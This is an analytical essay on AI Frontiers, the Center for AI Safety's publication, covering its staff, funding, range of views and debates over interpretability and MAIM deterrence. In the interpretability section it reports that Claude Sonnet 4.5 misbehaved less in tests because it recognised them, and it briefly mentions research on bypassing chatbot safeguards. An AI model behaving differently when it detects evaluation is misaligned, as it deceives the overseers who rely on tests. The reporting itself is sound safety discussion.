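# AI Frontiers, the Center for AI Safety's essay publication

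## What AI Frontiers says it is, and who runs it

AI Frontiers publishes essays online by specialists about the effects, risks and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, launched it on 7 April 2025 and funds it. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, is its editor-in-chief and also writes essays for it. AI Frontiers is not connected with the similarly named *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed academic journal.

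AI Frontiers promises readers a wide range of viewpoints, but its funder has firm views. Whether the publication can keep that promise depends partly on who chooses the essays and by what standard, and its own documents include some of this information.

### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks, a computer scientist, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. The organisation became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives and engineers in the AI industry signed it, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, a teaching page from the University of Texas. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among them. CAIS also lists signatories from outside the industry,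 such as the Cambridge physicist Martin Rees and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

CAIS does technical research, including work with Carnegie Mellon University on an automated way to bypass chatbots' safety measures. It also takes part in politics. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

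### From job advertisements to launch

CAIS seems to have first planned something closer to a magazine. Center for AI Safety's *Managing Editor* (2025), a job advertisement from that February, described a coming platform for journalism and analysis on AI's effects on national security, politics and the economy, with opinion pieces and explainers of new research. A matching advertisement, Center for AI Safety's *Senior Editor*, sought someone to screen pitches, check facts and sources, and edit both guest writers and in-house journalists. Neither advertisement names AI Frontiers, but the description and the timing, about six weeks before the launch, leave little doubt that it was the platform CAIS meant.

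CAIS's job advertisement for a managing editor lists two duties that are slightly in tension. The editor was to cultivate "a diverse range of authoritative voices" among contributors, and also to refine their arguments and storytelling "to align with the platform's mission". CAIS introduced the platform as part of its own mission, and it describes its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI". An editor who took the advertisement literally would therefore have had some licence to steer contributors' arguments towards that purpose. But the wording may be loose, and the platform's mission may be no more than clear public discussion.

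AI Frontiers opened on 7 April as more of a forum for experts than a newsroom. Its welcome note gave two reasons for starting it (AI Frontiers, 2025). The first was that discussion of AI's effects on labour markets, national security and much else needs several kinds of expertise, but the debate was "fragmented across platforms and siloed within disciplines". The second was that experts who wanted to join the debate had to put up with noisy social media or spend years building a following. AI Frontiers offered them a quicker way to reach technical experts, academic researchers and policymakers. It invited "scholars, practitioners, and the public" to contribute and promised new articles every week.

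Eight days later the Center for AI Safety announced the launch in its AI Safety Newsletter. In nearly the same words as AI Frontiers' submission page, CAIS wrote that AI's effects are wide-ranging and that dealing with them requires "varied viewpoints and expertise". The same issue reviewed *AI 2027*, a scenario from a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* describes how superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might arrive within a few years. CAIS recommended it but thought that deterrence between states could play a larger role in a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks later defended deterrence in AI Frontiers. CAIS, which funds AI Frontiers, therefore held positions from the start on questions that the publication was opening to debate.

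### Aims, topics and formats

AI Frontiers describes itself on its *About* page as "a platform for expert dialogue and debate on the impacts of artificial intelligence". It argues that AI is a complex topic that "demands a wide range of viewpoints", and says its authors are specialists from many fields. According to the page, it chooses submissions based on the importance of their ideas and the accessibility of their writing.

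Both criteria apply to individual essays, not to the range of views across the collection. An editor could follow them scrupulously and still publish a year of important, readable essays that all lean the same way. The first criterion also leaves much to the editor's judgement, because people who disagree about AI disagree above all about which ideas matter. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will rank the same submissions differently from someone who expects AI to be a slow, ordinary technology. AI Frontiers may well balance its selection in practice, but its criteria don't require it, so the only real way to check is to read the archive.

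The newsletter has its own version of AI Frontiers' *About*, with four named topics:

- Technology & Research
- Policy & Regulation
- Jobs & the Economy
- Peace & Security

The publication says it also covers other subjects. The list is broad enough to cover most public argument about AI, and none of its four headings presupposes that AI is dangerous.

Essays appear on the website and in an email newsletter, and many are also released as podcast episodes. Apple Podcasts lists CAIS as the publisher of the *AI Frontiers* podcast, and a company called TYPE III AUDIO supplies the narration. The podcast carried eight essays first published between 13 April and 19 June 2026, with running times from 11 to 27 minutes. They appeared slightly less than once a week, with a three-week gap from 20 April to 11 May. If the podcast carries every essay, the publication was roughly keeping to the weekly schedule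 it had promised, a year after launch.

### The team

As of June 2026, AI Frontiers had a team of seven. The first three people listed are all from CAIS. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, and Zhang, his co-founder at CAIS, is executive editor. Adam Khoja, the head of publications, does technical and policy research at CAIS, according to his author page, AI Frontiers' *Adam Khoja*. He studied mathematics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also written for the publication.

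Hendrycks has also advised an AI company, Elon Musk's xAI. He became its safety adviser in 2023 and still held the post in April 2025, the month AI Frontiers opened, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore government site. He received a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity. That removes the obvious financial motive to favor xAI, but an adviser may have loyalties that do not depend on pay, and AI Frontiers publishes essays about xAI's competitors.

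The two senior editors are academic philosophers. Simon Goldstein is an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong who works on AI safety, epistemology and the philosophy of language. He used to work at CAIS, according to AI Frontiers' *Simon Goldstein*, and is a senior visiting scholar at Forethought, a think tank on AI governance. Forethought's *Simon Goldstein* lists whether AIs have welfare and whether they should have rights among his research questions. His Forethought affiliation gives the team at least one link to a rival school of thought, since Hendrycks has used AI Frontiers to attack the views of two writers connected to Forethought.

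Wesley Holliday, the other senior editor, is a philosopher at Berkeley and an affiliate of its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He edits the journal *Philosophical Logic* and helps organise workshops on social choice and its uses in AI ethics and safety. Social choice is the theory of how groups combine their members' preferences into a decision. Holliday and Goldstein bring academic experience to a team whose other leaders are from CAIS, though both work on AI safety too.

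Laura Hiscott has the kind of background CAIS asked for in its advertisements. She studied physics at Imperial College London and has worked in science communication for more than six years, in press offices and at magazines. AI Frontiers calls her a "core contributor" in its team list and a staff writer on her own page, *Laura Hiscott*. Arunim Agarwal, the associate editor, is the last of the seven.

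The staff has changed since the launch. In April 2025 CAIS introduced Jason Hausenloy as a staff writer at AI Frontiers, and he wrote or co-wrote two of the six essays that CAIS recommended to its newsletter readers. By June 2026 he was no longer on the team list. The list also had no managing editor, a post that CAIS had advertised before the launch. CAIS also employs an associate editor, Jakub Kraus, who previously wrote about AI for the legal publication Lawfare and, before that, the Center for AI Policy. Lawfare's page *Jakub Kraus* lists him at CAIS but doesn't mention AI Frontiers, and he is not on the team list.

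AI Frontiers also lists advisers, under a separate heading from its staff. It doesn't describe their duties on its About page, and neither the welcome note nor CAIS's launch announcement mentions them. Eminent advisers can lend a publication credibility without reading any submissions, so their presence is weak evidence about how it chooses essays.

### Submitting an essay

AI Frontiers invites submissions from the public in its welcome note, but on its About page it invites them "from experts from a wide set of disciplines". The second wording fits the publication's description of its authors as specialists. A writer without credentials can presumably submit an essay, but the editors will probably ask what their expertise is.

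AI Frontiers' submission page, *Publish an Article*, repeats the welcome note's case for the publication and gives advice on style. It suggests that writers explain their idea in person to someone from another field, then write it down the way they said it. Alternatively, they can make a ten-minute slideshow, practise talking through it, and base the text on the spoken version. According to AI Frontiers, this stops people from talking past each other and helps writers find their own main ideas. Writers submit their finished pieces through an upload form.

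The page has no rules on length, payment or the use of AI in writing. It also contains no request for authors to declare conflicts of interest and no offer of a right of reply to people criticised in an essay. AI Frontiers suggests that authors review its separate Submission Guidelines for further instructions before they submit.

Conflicts of interest matter more at AI Frontiers than at a general magazine. Many AI experts work for companies that build AI, organisations that campaign about it, or governments that regulate it, and AI Frontiers wants these people to write for it. A reader of an essay on chip exports, for example, would want to know whether its author has a stake in the outcome. The short biographies on author pages give the author's employer, but an author can have other interests too.

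The submission page also doesn't describe what happens after the upload or say who makes the final decision, including when the author is the editor-in-chief. CAIS advertised for a senior editor to evaluate pitches and work with contributors to verify claims and data, and the publication may follow that plan.

### What readers learn about independence

AI Frontiers discloses who funds it. Its About page names CAIS as its supporter and describes CAIS as a nonprofit organisation. Dan Hendrycks's author page is more explicit: he is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers and also the founder and director of CAIS, "which funds this publication".

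The word "nonprofit" is accurate but leaves out the advocacy, which CAIS mentions elsewhere. When the Center for AI Safety announced Josué Estrada's appointment as chief operating officer, it listed AI Frontiers among its "flagship communications platforms". This differs from a platform for debate, because an organisation usually uses a communications platform to reach people with its own message. The two descriptions are compatible if CAIS believes that open debate among experts will by itself draw attention to AI's risks, and it may well believe that. But neither AI Frontiers' About page nor its welcome note commits CAIS to staying out of editorial decisions, and such a commitment would mean little with CAIS's director as editor-in-chief.

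The label "Guest Commentary" is harder to defend. Newspapers use it, or something like it, for articles by people who are not on the staff, so that readers do not take the opinions for the paper's own. AI Frontiers put it on its own welcome note, which it signed "The AI Frontiers Editorial Board" in the newsletter. The label also appeared on *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an attack on a branch of AI research. The newsletter byline for that essay names Hendrycks, the editor-in-chief, and Hiscott, a staff writer. Sixteen months later, the label appeared on *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which is listed on Hendrycks's author page and discusses the moral views of people at AI companies.

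Most likely, the website's template puts the label on every article and nobody has changed it. Nothing suggests an attempt to hide who Hendrycks is, since his author page states it plainly. But the label presents the editor-in-chief as a guest in his own publication, so readers who rely on it to separate outside opinion from the views of the people in charge will mistake his views for outside opinion.

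## Who writes for it and what they write about

Three lists cover 67 of the essays in AI Frontiers' archive, enough to test how wide its range of views is. The Center for AI Safety's podcast feed has 46 essays, first published between 9 April 2025 and 2 March 2026. The podcast's Apple page adds eight from 27 March to 16 June 2026. The other 13 were the newest on the website on 19 November 2026, when the latest, Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, was published.

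These 67 essays are a sample of the archive that leaves out most of March 2026 and much of that summer. The podcast feed also lacks some essays, including four of the six that CAIS recommended at the launch. An outside index, *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Frontiers*, lists 45 episodes up to 19 June 2025, whereas the feed has 21 for the same period. Most of the extra episodes are probably repeats. According to the feed's file data, 20 of those 21 recordings date from a single five-minute stretch on 17 June 2025, which suggests that CAIS replaced an earlier set.

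### Subjects

The table sorts the sample under AI Frontiers' own four topics, plus a fifth for ethics and social life. Each essay counts once, under a topic assigned from its title and summary.

| Subject | 9 April 2025 to 2 March 2026 | 27 March to 16 June 2026 | Newest 13 on 19 November 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace & Security | 17 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Policy & Regulation | 12 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
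| Technology & Research | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Jobs & the Economy | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ethics and society | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 46 | 8 | 13 | 67 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Chip exports, for example, involve both policy and security, but count here as security. Security and policy together make up about two-thirds of the sample, and moving a few essays would not change this main result. About a quarter of all the essays deal with rivalry between the United States and China. Only about an eighth deal with jobs and the economy, although labour markets came before national security in the welcome note.

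### Publication rhythm

AI Frontiers promised weekly articles and averaged about one a week in its first 11 months, with 46 essays in its feed for just under 47 weeks. At least one new essay appeared in 23 of the first 25 weeks, up to late September 2025, but in only nine of the next 23. The feed has none between 16 December and 28 January.

The podcast leaves out some essays, so these figures are minimums and a few of the gaps may not be real. But many recordings would have to be missing to fill 14 empty weeks out of 23, so AI Frontiers probably fell short of weekly publication that autumn and winter. It seems to have recovered by autumn 2026. The website lists nine essays from Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* in September to Williams's in mid-November, with the last two dated exactly a week apart.

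### Authors

The sample has 74 authors, and 66 appear only once. Staff writer Laura Hiscott has the most essays, with six, followed by Hendrycks with four. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, has three, the most of any outside contributor.

Past or present staff of CAIS or AI Frontiers wrote or co-wrote nine of the 67 essays, or ten counting one that Simon Goldstein, now a senior editor, co-wrote in May 2025. Staff wrote or co-wrote three of the eight essays from April 2025 but only one of the 25 dated 2026. By this measure, AI Frontiers has become a place where outsiders publish, as it said it would.

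The staff's influence also extends beyond the essays they sign. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), by Adam Khoja and Hiscott, discusses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of mental abilities. A note at the top discloses that Khoja co-authored the study behind the definition, and that Hendrycks, the study's lead author and the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, "provided substantial input" while Khoja and Hiscott were drafting the essay.

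The podcast's lists rarely give authors' employers, so they don't show exactly how many outsiders come from universities, think tanks and companies, but the essays show a broad mix. David Kirichenko drew on his reporting with Ukrainian drone units to argue that AI is eroding the norms of war. Rosario Mastrogiacomo wrote about AI agents based on his work in corporate cybersecurity. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued against copying nuclear treaties in AI governance and noted that they were not speaking for the US Department of Defense.

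At least five essays came from elsewhere. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and the policy writer Anton Leicht each cross-published a piece from their own newsletters, and Edward Parker's came from the research organisation RAND. Two more are book excerpts. These authors already had publishers or readers of their own, so they had less need for AI Frontiers' offer to spare experts the years it takes to build a following. Republishing their work still helps readers, who can see it alongside essays by people who disagree with them.

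### The first essays

The six essays that CAIS recommended at the launch covered a wide range of subjects:

- Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that racing China to superintelligence would damage America's own national security.
- Frazier imagined an encyclopedia entry from 2034 about a "Great Compute Shortage", in which China blockades Taiwan, Russia sabotages the main maker of chipmaking machines, and slow approval procedures hold up the recovery. He wanted governments to clear such obstacles so that AI's benefits could spread.
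- Malcolm Murray proposed that people managing AI risk learn from other industries.
- Noam Kolt discussed the difficulty of governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- Andy Zou and Jason Hausenloy looked at how people trick AI models into misbehaving, and at attempts to prevent it.
- Hausenloy, then on the staff, opposed sales of a particular Nvidia chip to China.

The range of opinion was narrower. Five of the six wrote about a danger and ways to reduce it, and only Frazier worried mainly about too little AI.

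### Some later essays

Frazier also took part in the most direct argument between guests in the sample. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (June 2025), he opposed letting states decide when AI developers must pay for harm. He argued that differing state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers, that norms for AI were too new for courts to apply, and that judges lacked the expertise. He therefore favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Eight days later, Gabriel Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that Frazier had overlooked the limits of federal regulation and the particular strengths of liability law, which can make developers take account of harm to people who never used their product. Two weeks after that, Kristin O'Donoghue also attacked the moratorium. Frazier was outnumbered, but he made his case in his own words and at full length.

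AI Frontiers gave similar space to both sides of the debate over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthony Aguirre warned in August 2025 that releasing AGI openly would spread it without guardrails and end with AI replacing humanity. Two weeks later, Ben Brooks argued in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that regulators lack the solid evidence needed to justify restrictions, and that too much caution could leave a few companies in control of AI.

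The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel has written two essays about what governments should do. The first, from April 2026, recommends rewarding safety at a time when legislators are passing few rules, with rewards that include corporate incentives, guaranteed markets and prestige. Arbel's model is Volvo, which let its competitors use the three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a reputation for safety that helped it sell cars. *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, published by autumn 2026, goes further. It rejects public ownership of AI companies as harmful, but would let the government tax them to address inequality and order them to pause as a safeguard against catastrophe.

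The economist Benjamin Jones is more hopeful about jobs than most coverage of AI layoffs. *How AI Could Benefit the Workers it Displaces* (March 2026) begins with Block, a company that was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. Jones argues that treating AI as simply a replacement for labour is misleading, because automation also lowers prices and creates bottlenecks. When machines make something more cheaply, people's wages buy more of it. When machines speed up most of a process, the remaining human tasks limit output, so the people who do them can become more valuable. The argument is stronger for workers as a group than for the individuals Block dismissed, who may not be able to do the tasks that remain. In April 2025, Frazier and Graham Hardig proposed a new form of unemployment insurance for dismissed workers like these.

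Anton Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (May 2026) explains why economists' published forecasts of AI's contribution to growth range from 0.1% to 30% a year, a gap that approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Shenk traces the disagreement to three questions: which jobs AI can automate, whether the economy can absorb what AI companies produce, and whether AI can automate innovation itself. He gives a sceptical and an "explosive" answer to each question, then lists indicators that would help settle it.

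In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (June 2026), Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, responds to a fear that had been in the news. Researchers at King's College London had found that language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer argues that AI will not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He worries instead that it may draw the people who will decide into expensive arms races, mislead them about an enemy's intentions and leave them less time to think.

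Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (November 2025) that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, should not be left to a small group of experts. Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to a flood of scam advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. The government sent 200,000 text messages at random asking citizens what to do. Then 447 people, chosen to mirror the population, discussed the problem in groups of ten. Within months parliament unanimously backed new laws, and Tang reports that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025. This is good evidence that ordinary citizens can help write sensible rules quickly, but weaker evidence about alignment in general, because almost no one wants scam advertisements, while people disagree deeply about many of the values an AI system might follow.

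### A test case: selling AI chips to China

Chip sales to China are a good test of the range of views in AI Frontiers, because informed people disagree about them and the publication often covers them. The United States uses export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, to keep its most advanced AI chips from China. Six essays in the sample are mainly about these controls.

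Hausenloy wrote the first, *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (April 2025). Nvidia had developed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping it within US export limits but still attractive for advanced AI. The Trump administration was reportedly about to block the chip but held back after a dinner attended by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hausenloy argued that continued sales undermined the president's goal of American leadership in AI.

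Hiscott took the same side in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (December 2025), written a week after the government approved sales of a stronger chip, the H200. She first sets out the administration's reasoning. If America sells the world its chips, models and software, other countries will not adopt a rival's, and the US will keep its influence over the technology. Hiscott has three objections:

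- Exporting chips weakens other parts of the American AI industry.
- China has too few AI chips to take much of the world market from the US, so the threat that justifies the exports is remote.
- The sales have consequences for national security that a purely commercial strategy ignores.

Her alternative is to rent American AI technology to foreign customers instead of selling it.

Three guest essays are about how well the export controls work. In July 2025 the historian Chris Miller found that limits on selling chipmaking tools had greatly slowed China's chip industry. Limits on chips had not stopped Chinese companies from building highly competitive AI models, but Miller still concluded that export controls had given the US a commanding lead. Smugglers get tens of thousands of chips past the controls each year, and Scott Mulligan examined a bill that would respond by requiring exported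 chips to verify their location. In February 2026 Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula called for tighter limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component that makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled seven million of these memory chips from Samsung in the month before earlier limits took effect.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan come closest to the other side in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026). They take the government's decision to export as given and propose limiting the damage by managing America's relative advantage in computing power. They measure a country's computing power as its stock of AI processors, weighted by effectiveness, and put the American lead at roughly 10 to 1. They value the lead because more computing power supports more research, more customers for American AI products and more government influence over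 how AI develops.

Suppose the US has ten units of computing power and China has one. Selling China another quarter of a unit cuts the US lead from 10:1 to 8:1, even if American buyers still get everything they need. To keep the ratio at 10:1, the US would have to add ten units at home for every unit it sold to China. A government that managed this ratio could therefore still approve exports, but it would have a reason to refuse large orders whenever American supply was short.

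None of the six essays defends freer sales outright, a notable gap given that the US government holds that position. An advocate could easily have cited Miller's finding that Chinese companies built strong models despite the limits, and argued that each refused sale gives Chinese chipmakers a customer. Perhaps nobody submitted such an essay, since officials and Nvidia have other ways to reach the public. Readers of AI Frontiers therefore learn the argument for exports mainly from authors who reject it or merely accept that its supporters have won.

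### Common and missing positions

The typical essay in the sample assumes that AI is advancing fast and could do great harm, then recommends a specific remedy. Authors have proposed insurance, liability, identity numbers for AI agents, and hardware that would let rival countries check each other's AI projects. They disagree mostly about which remedies would work. A smaller group goes further. Aguirre does not want companies to build AI they cannot control, and the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that stopping the race to AGI is entirely possible and that business interests stand in the way.

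Only three of the 67 essays, two by Frazier and the one by Brooks, mainly argue that governments should restrain AI developers less. All three date from the first five months. No essay in the sample urges companies to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, and none mainly argues that fears of human extinction are far-fetched. Goldstein and Peter Salib find flaws in the classic arguments for extinction risk, but they offer new arguments in their place.

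Critics who care most about the harm AI is already doing are also largely absent. Many researchers and campaigners focus on problems such as discrimination by automated systems or the electricity and water that data centres use. AI Frontiers has published essays on some current problems, including loneliness among chatbot users and nurses who assess patients less accurately when an AI tool misleads them. But no essay in the sample is mainly about discrimination or the environment.

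## Three disputes its essays took part in

Dan Hendrycks, the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, has used it to argue for some of his most contested views. He has attacked a popular branch of AI safety research, defended his own theory of deterrence between states, and warned that moral beliefs common at AI companies could lead to human extinction. If AI Frontiers is a forum for debate, specialists who disagree with him should be able to reply there.

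### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal parts and their interactions. Developers design a training process that sets billions of numbers, called weights, instead of writing these parts by hand. Nobody fully understands how the weights produce an answer. Researchers hope that by tracing how a model reaches its answers, they could catch it deceiving people even when those answers looked fine.

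In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and was optimistic that it could produce an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also expected benefits outside safety. He wrote that interpretability could help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins, and that opaque models make it harder to judge whether an AI is sentient.

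Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott answered the next month in AI Frontiers with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that the research had produced almost nothing and that people planning for AI safety should assume it will not succeed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott expect large-scale patterns in AI models to be more informative than small components, because the models consist of huge numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists likewise do not predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people can only work with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. Producing one would mean compressing the model about a billion times. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built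 a much simpler model in the first place. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The point about size is a strong objection to explaining a whole model completely, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. A safety team might need to explain only that behaviour, much as a doctor can find a blocked artery without describing every cell in the body.

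Hendrycks and Hiscott then give five examples of techniques that disappointed:

- **Feature visualisation** (2015) shows what makes a single neuron in an image classifier respond. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers, for example, but many respond to several unrelated things.
- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
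- **Neurons in BERT**, an early language model, seemed to respond to sentences of a particular kind. In a 2021 paper, researchers tried another dataset and the pattern vanished.
- **Chinchilla**, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, took researchers months to analyse for a single task. The neurons they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- **Sparse autoencoders** try to break a model's internal activity into a small number of meaningful features. When DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages, a simple baseline did better.

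Saliency maps don't really belong on this list, because they relate a decision to parts of the input rather than reverse-engineering the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts them in a separate category from mechanistic methods. The essay's opening also differs between versions. In the newsletter, AI Frontiers said that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. The website has the narrower claim that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, which matches DeepMind's own account.

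As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find the pattern that is associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so he is comparing a rival approach with his own.

The newsletter carried two readers' replies. One objected that representation engineering also makes doubtful assumptions, because it treats concepts as fixed directions in a model's internal activity. The other, signed John, described his study of a small language model trained further on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of the 15 features he examined, 13 had almost no effect on the model's predictions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But when he grouped features that were active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the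 best single feature. He concluded that the contrast between studying parts and studying patterns was less clear-cut than the essay suggested.

Longer replies to this kind of scepticism appeared elsewhere. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published by Christopher Potts of Stanford in August 2025, responds to the view that explanations of complex systems must themselves become too complex to use. The most telling evidence came around the start of December, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of plan in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing and that the goal still felt far out of reach. It also reported useful partial results, including that sparse autoencoders had helped researchers discover a model's hidden goal. The team had still moved away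 from sparse autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

DeepMind's main example was a problem that Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In safety tests before its release, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. DeepMind said that subtracting the pattern might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, but thought this unlikely.

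This example supports both sides. The researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which is close to the method Hendrycks favours, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But they were interpretability researchers using skills they had built by studying models' internals, and Barez and colleagues include representation engineering in their survey of mechanistic interpretability. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call the successful methods.

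Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple tests for whether a model's internal activity contains particular information. Leo Gao disagreed with the retreat, arguing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers were finding ever simpler and more faithful circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a task. DeepMind had seen no sign that models designed to be easier to interpret would become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

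Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can handle the most serious failures, and they warn that partial understanding could create false confidence. But they argue that testing a model's behaviour is not enough to catch sophisticated deception, which is a reason to keep studying its internal workings. Hendrycks and Hiscott were probably right to doubt complete reverse-engineering, but their claim that returns had been "roughly nonexistent" was too strong.

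### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

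According to the theory, a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert interference and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is feasible because leading AI projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate.

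Under MAIM, states would act before a rival obtained superintelligence. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power instead avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. The clearest trigger for MAIM would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build better AIs without human help. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that sabotage might be hard to trace and retaliation unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require tracing the sabotage or retaliating for it, because sabotage sets a project back regardless of who carried it out.

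#### Could states see a rival's project?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may struggle to observe each other's AI development, and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence in general. They say MAIM would improve visibility through measures such as AI-assisted inspections of data centres and checks on the location of chips.

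Poor visibility would be dangerous without MAIM, but that is only a partial answer, because MAIM requires states to see a threat in time to sabotage it. David Abecassis added that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and suggest that states could agree on earlier limits if they turned out to have too little time.

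#### Would the threat stop anyone?

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues made perhaps the strongest objection. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage does little to deter racing.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth nothing, and a racing state has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage. Racing is then worth 10 on average, so the state should race. To deter it, rivals would have to impose a penalty of more than about 11, beyond the loss of the project, because the state would face that penalty 90% of the time.

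Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state determined to seek superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals could take this as confirmation of hostile intent and consider stronger measures. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a race or steers it towards safer methods. That is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM deters states from seeking superintelligence.

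#### Would it lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues also warned that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression and sabotage is self-defence against it. They argue that without agreed rules, frightened states would be more likely to attack, and countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war. They want states to discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response, starting with mild responses.

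Other critics doubted that MAIM has clear enough red lines, meaning thresholds that would provoke sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, tested the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. It concluded that the proposal did not meet them in its current form. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion is a red line and that vague ones can work too. They point out that the United States has never specified exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas no comparable event would mark the day when AIs took over the last of a laboratory's research.

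#### Where the debate took place

AI Frontiers published both Arnold's critique and the reply, so its readers could read at least one critic's case in full. They got other critics' arguments mainly through Hendrycks and Khoja's summaries. MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published on their own sites. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions and reviews the reasons to believe or doubt each claim. This format suits the debate because a reader can accept that states would want to sabotage a rival but doubt that they could.

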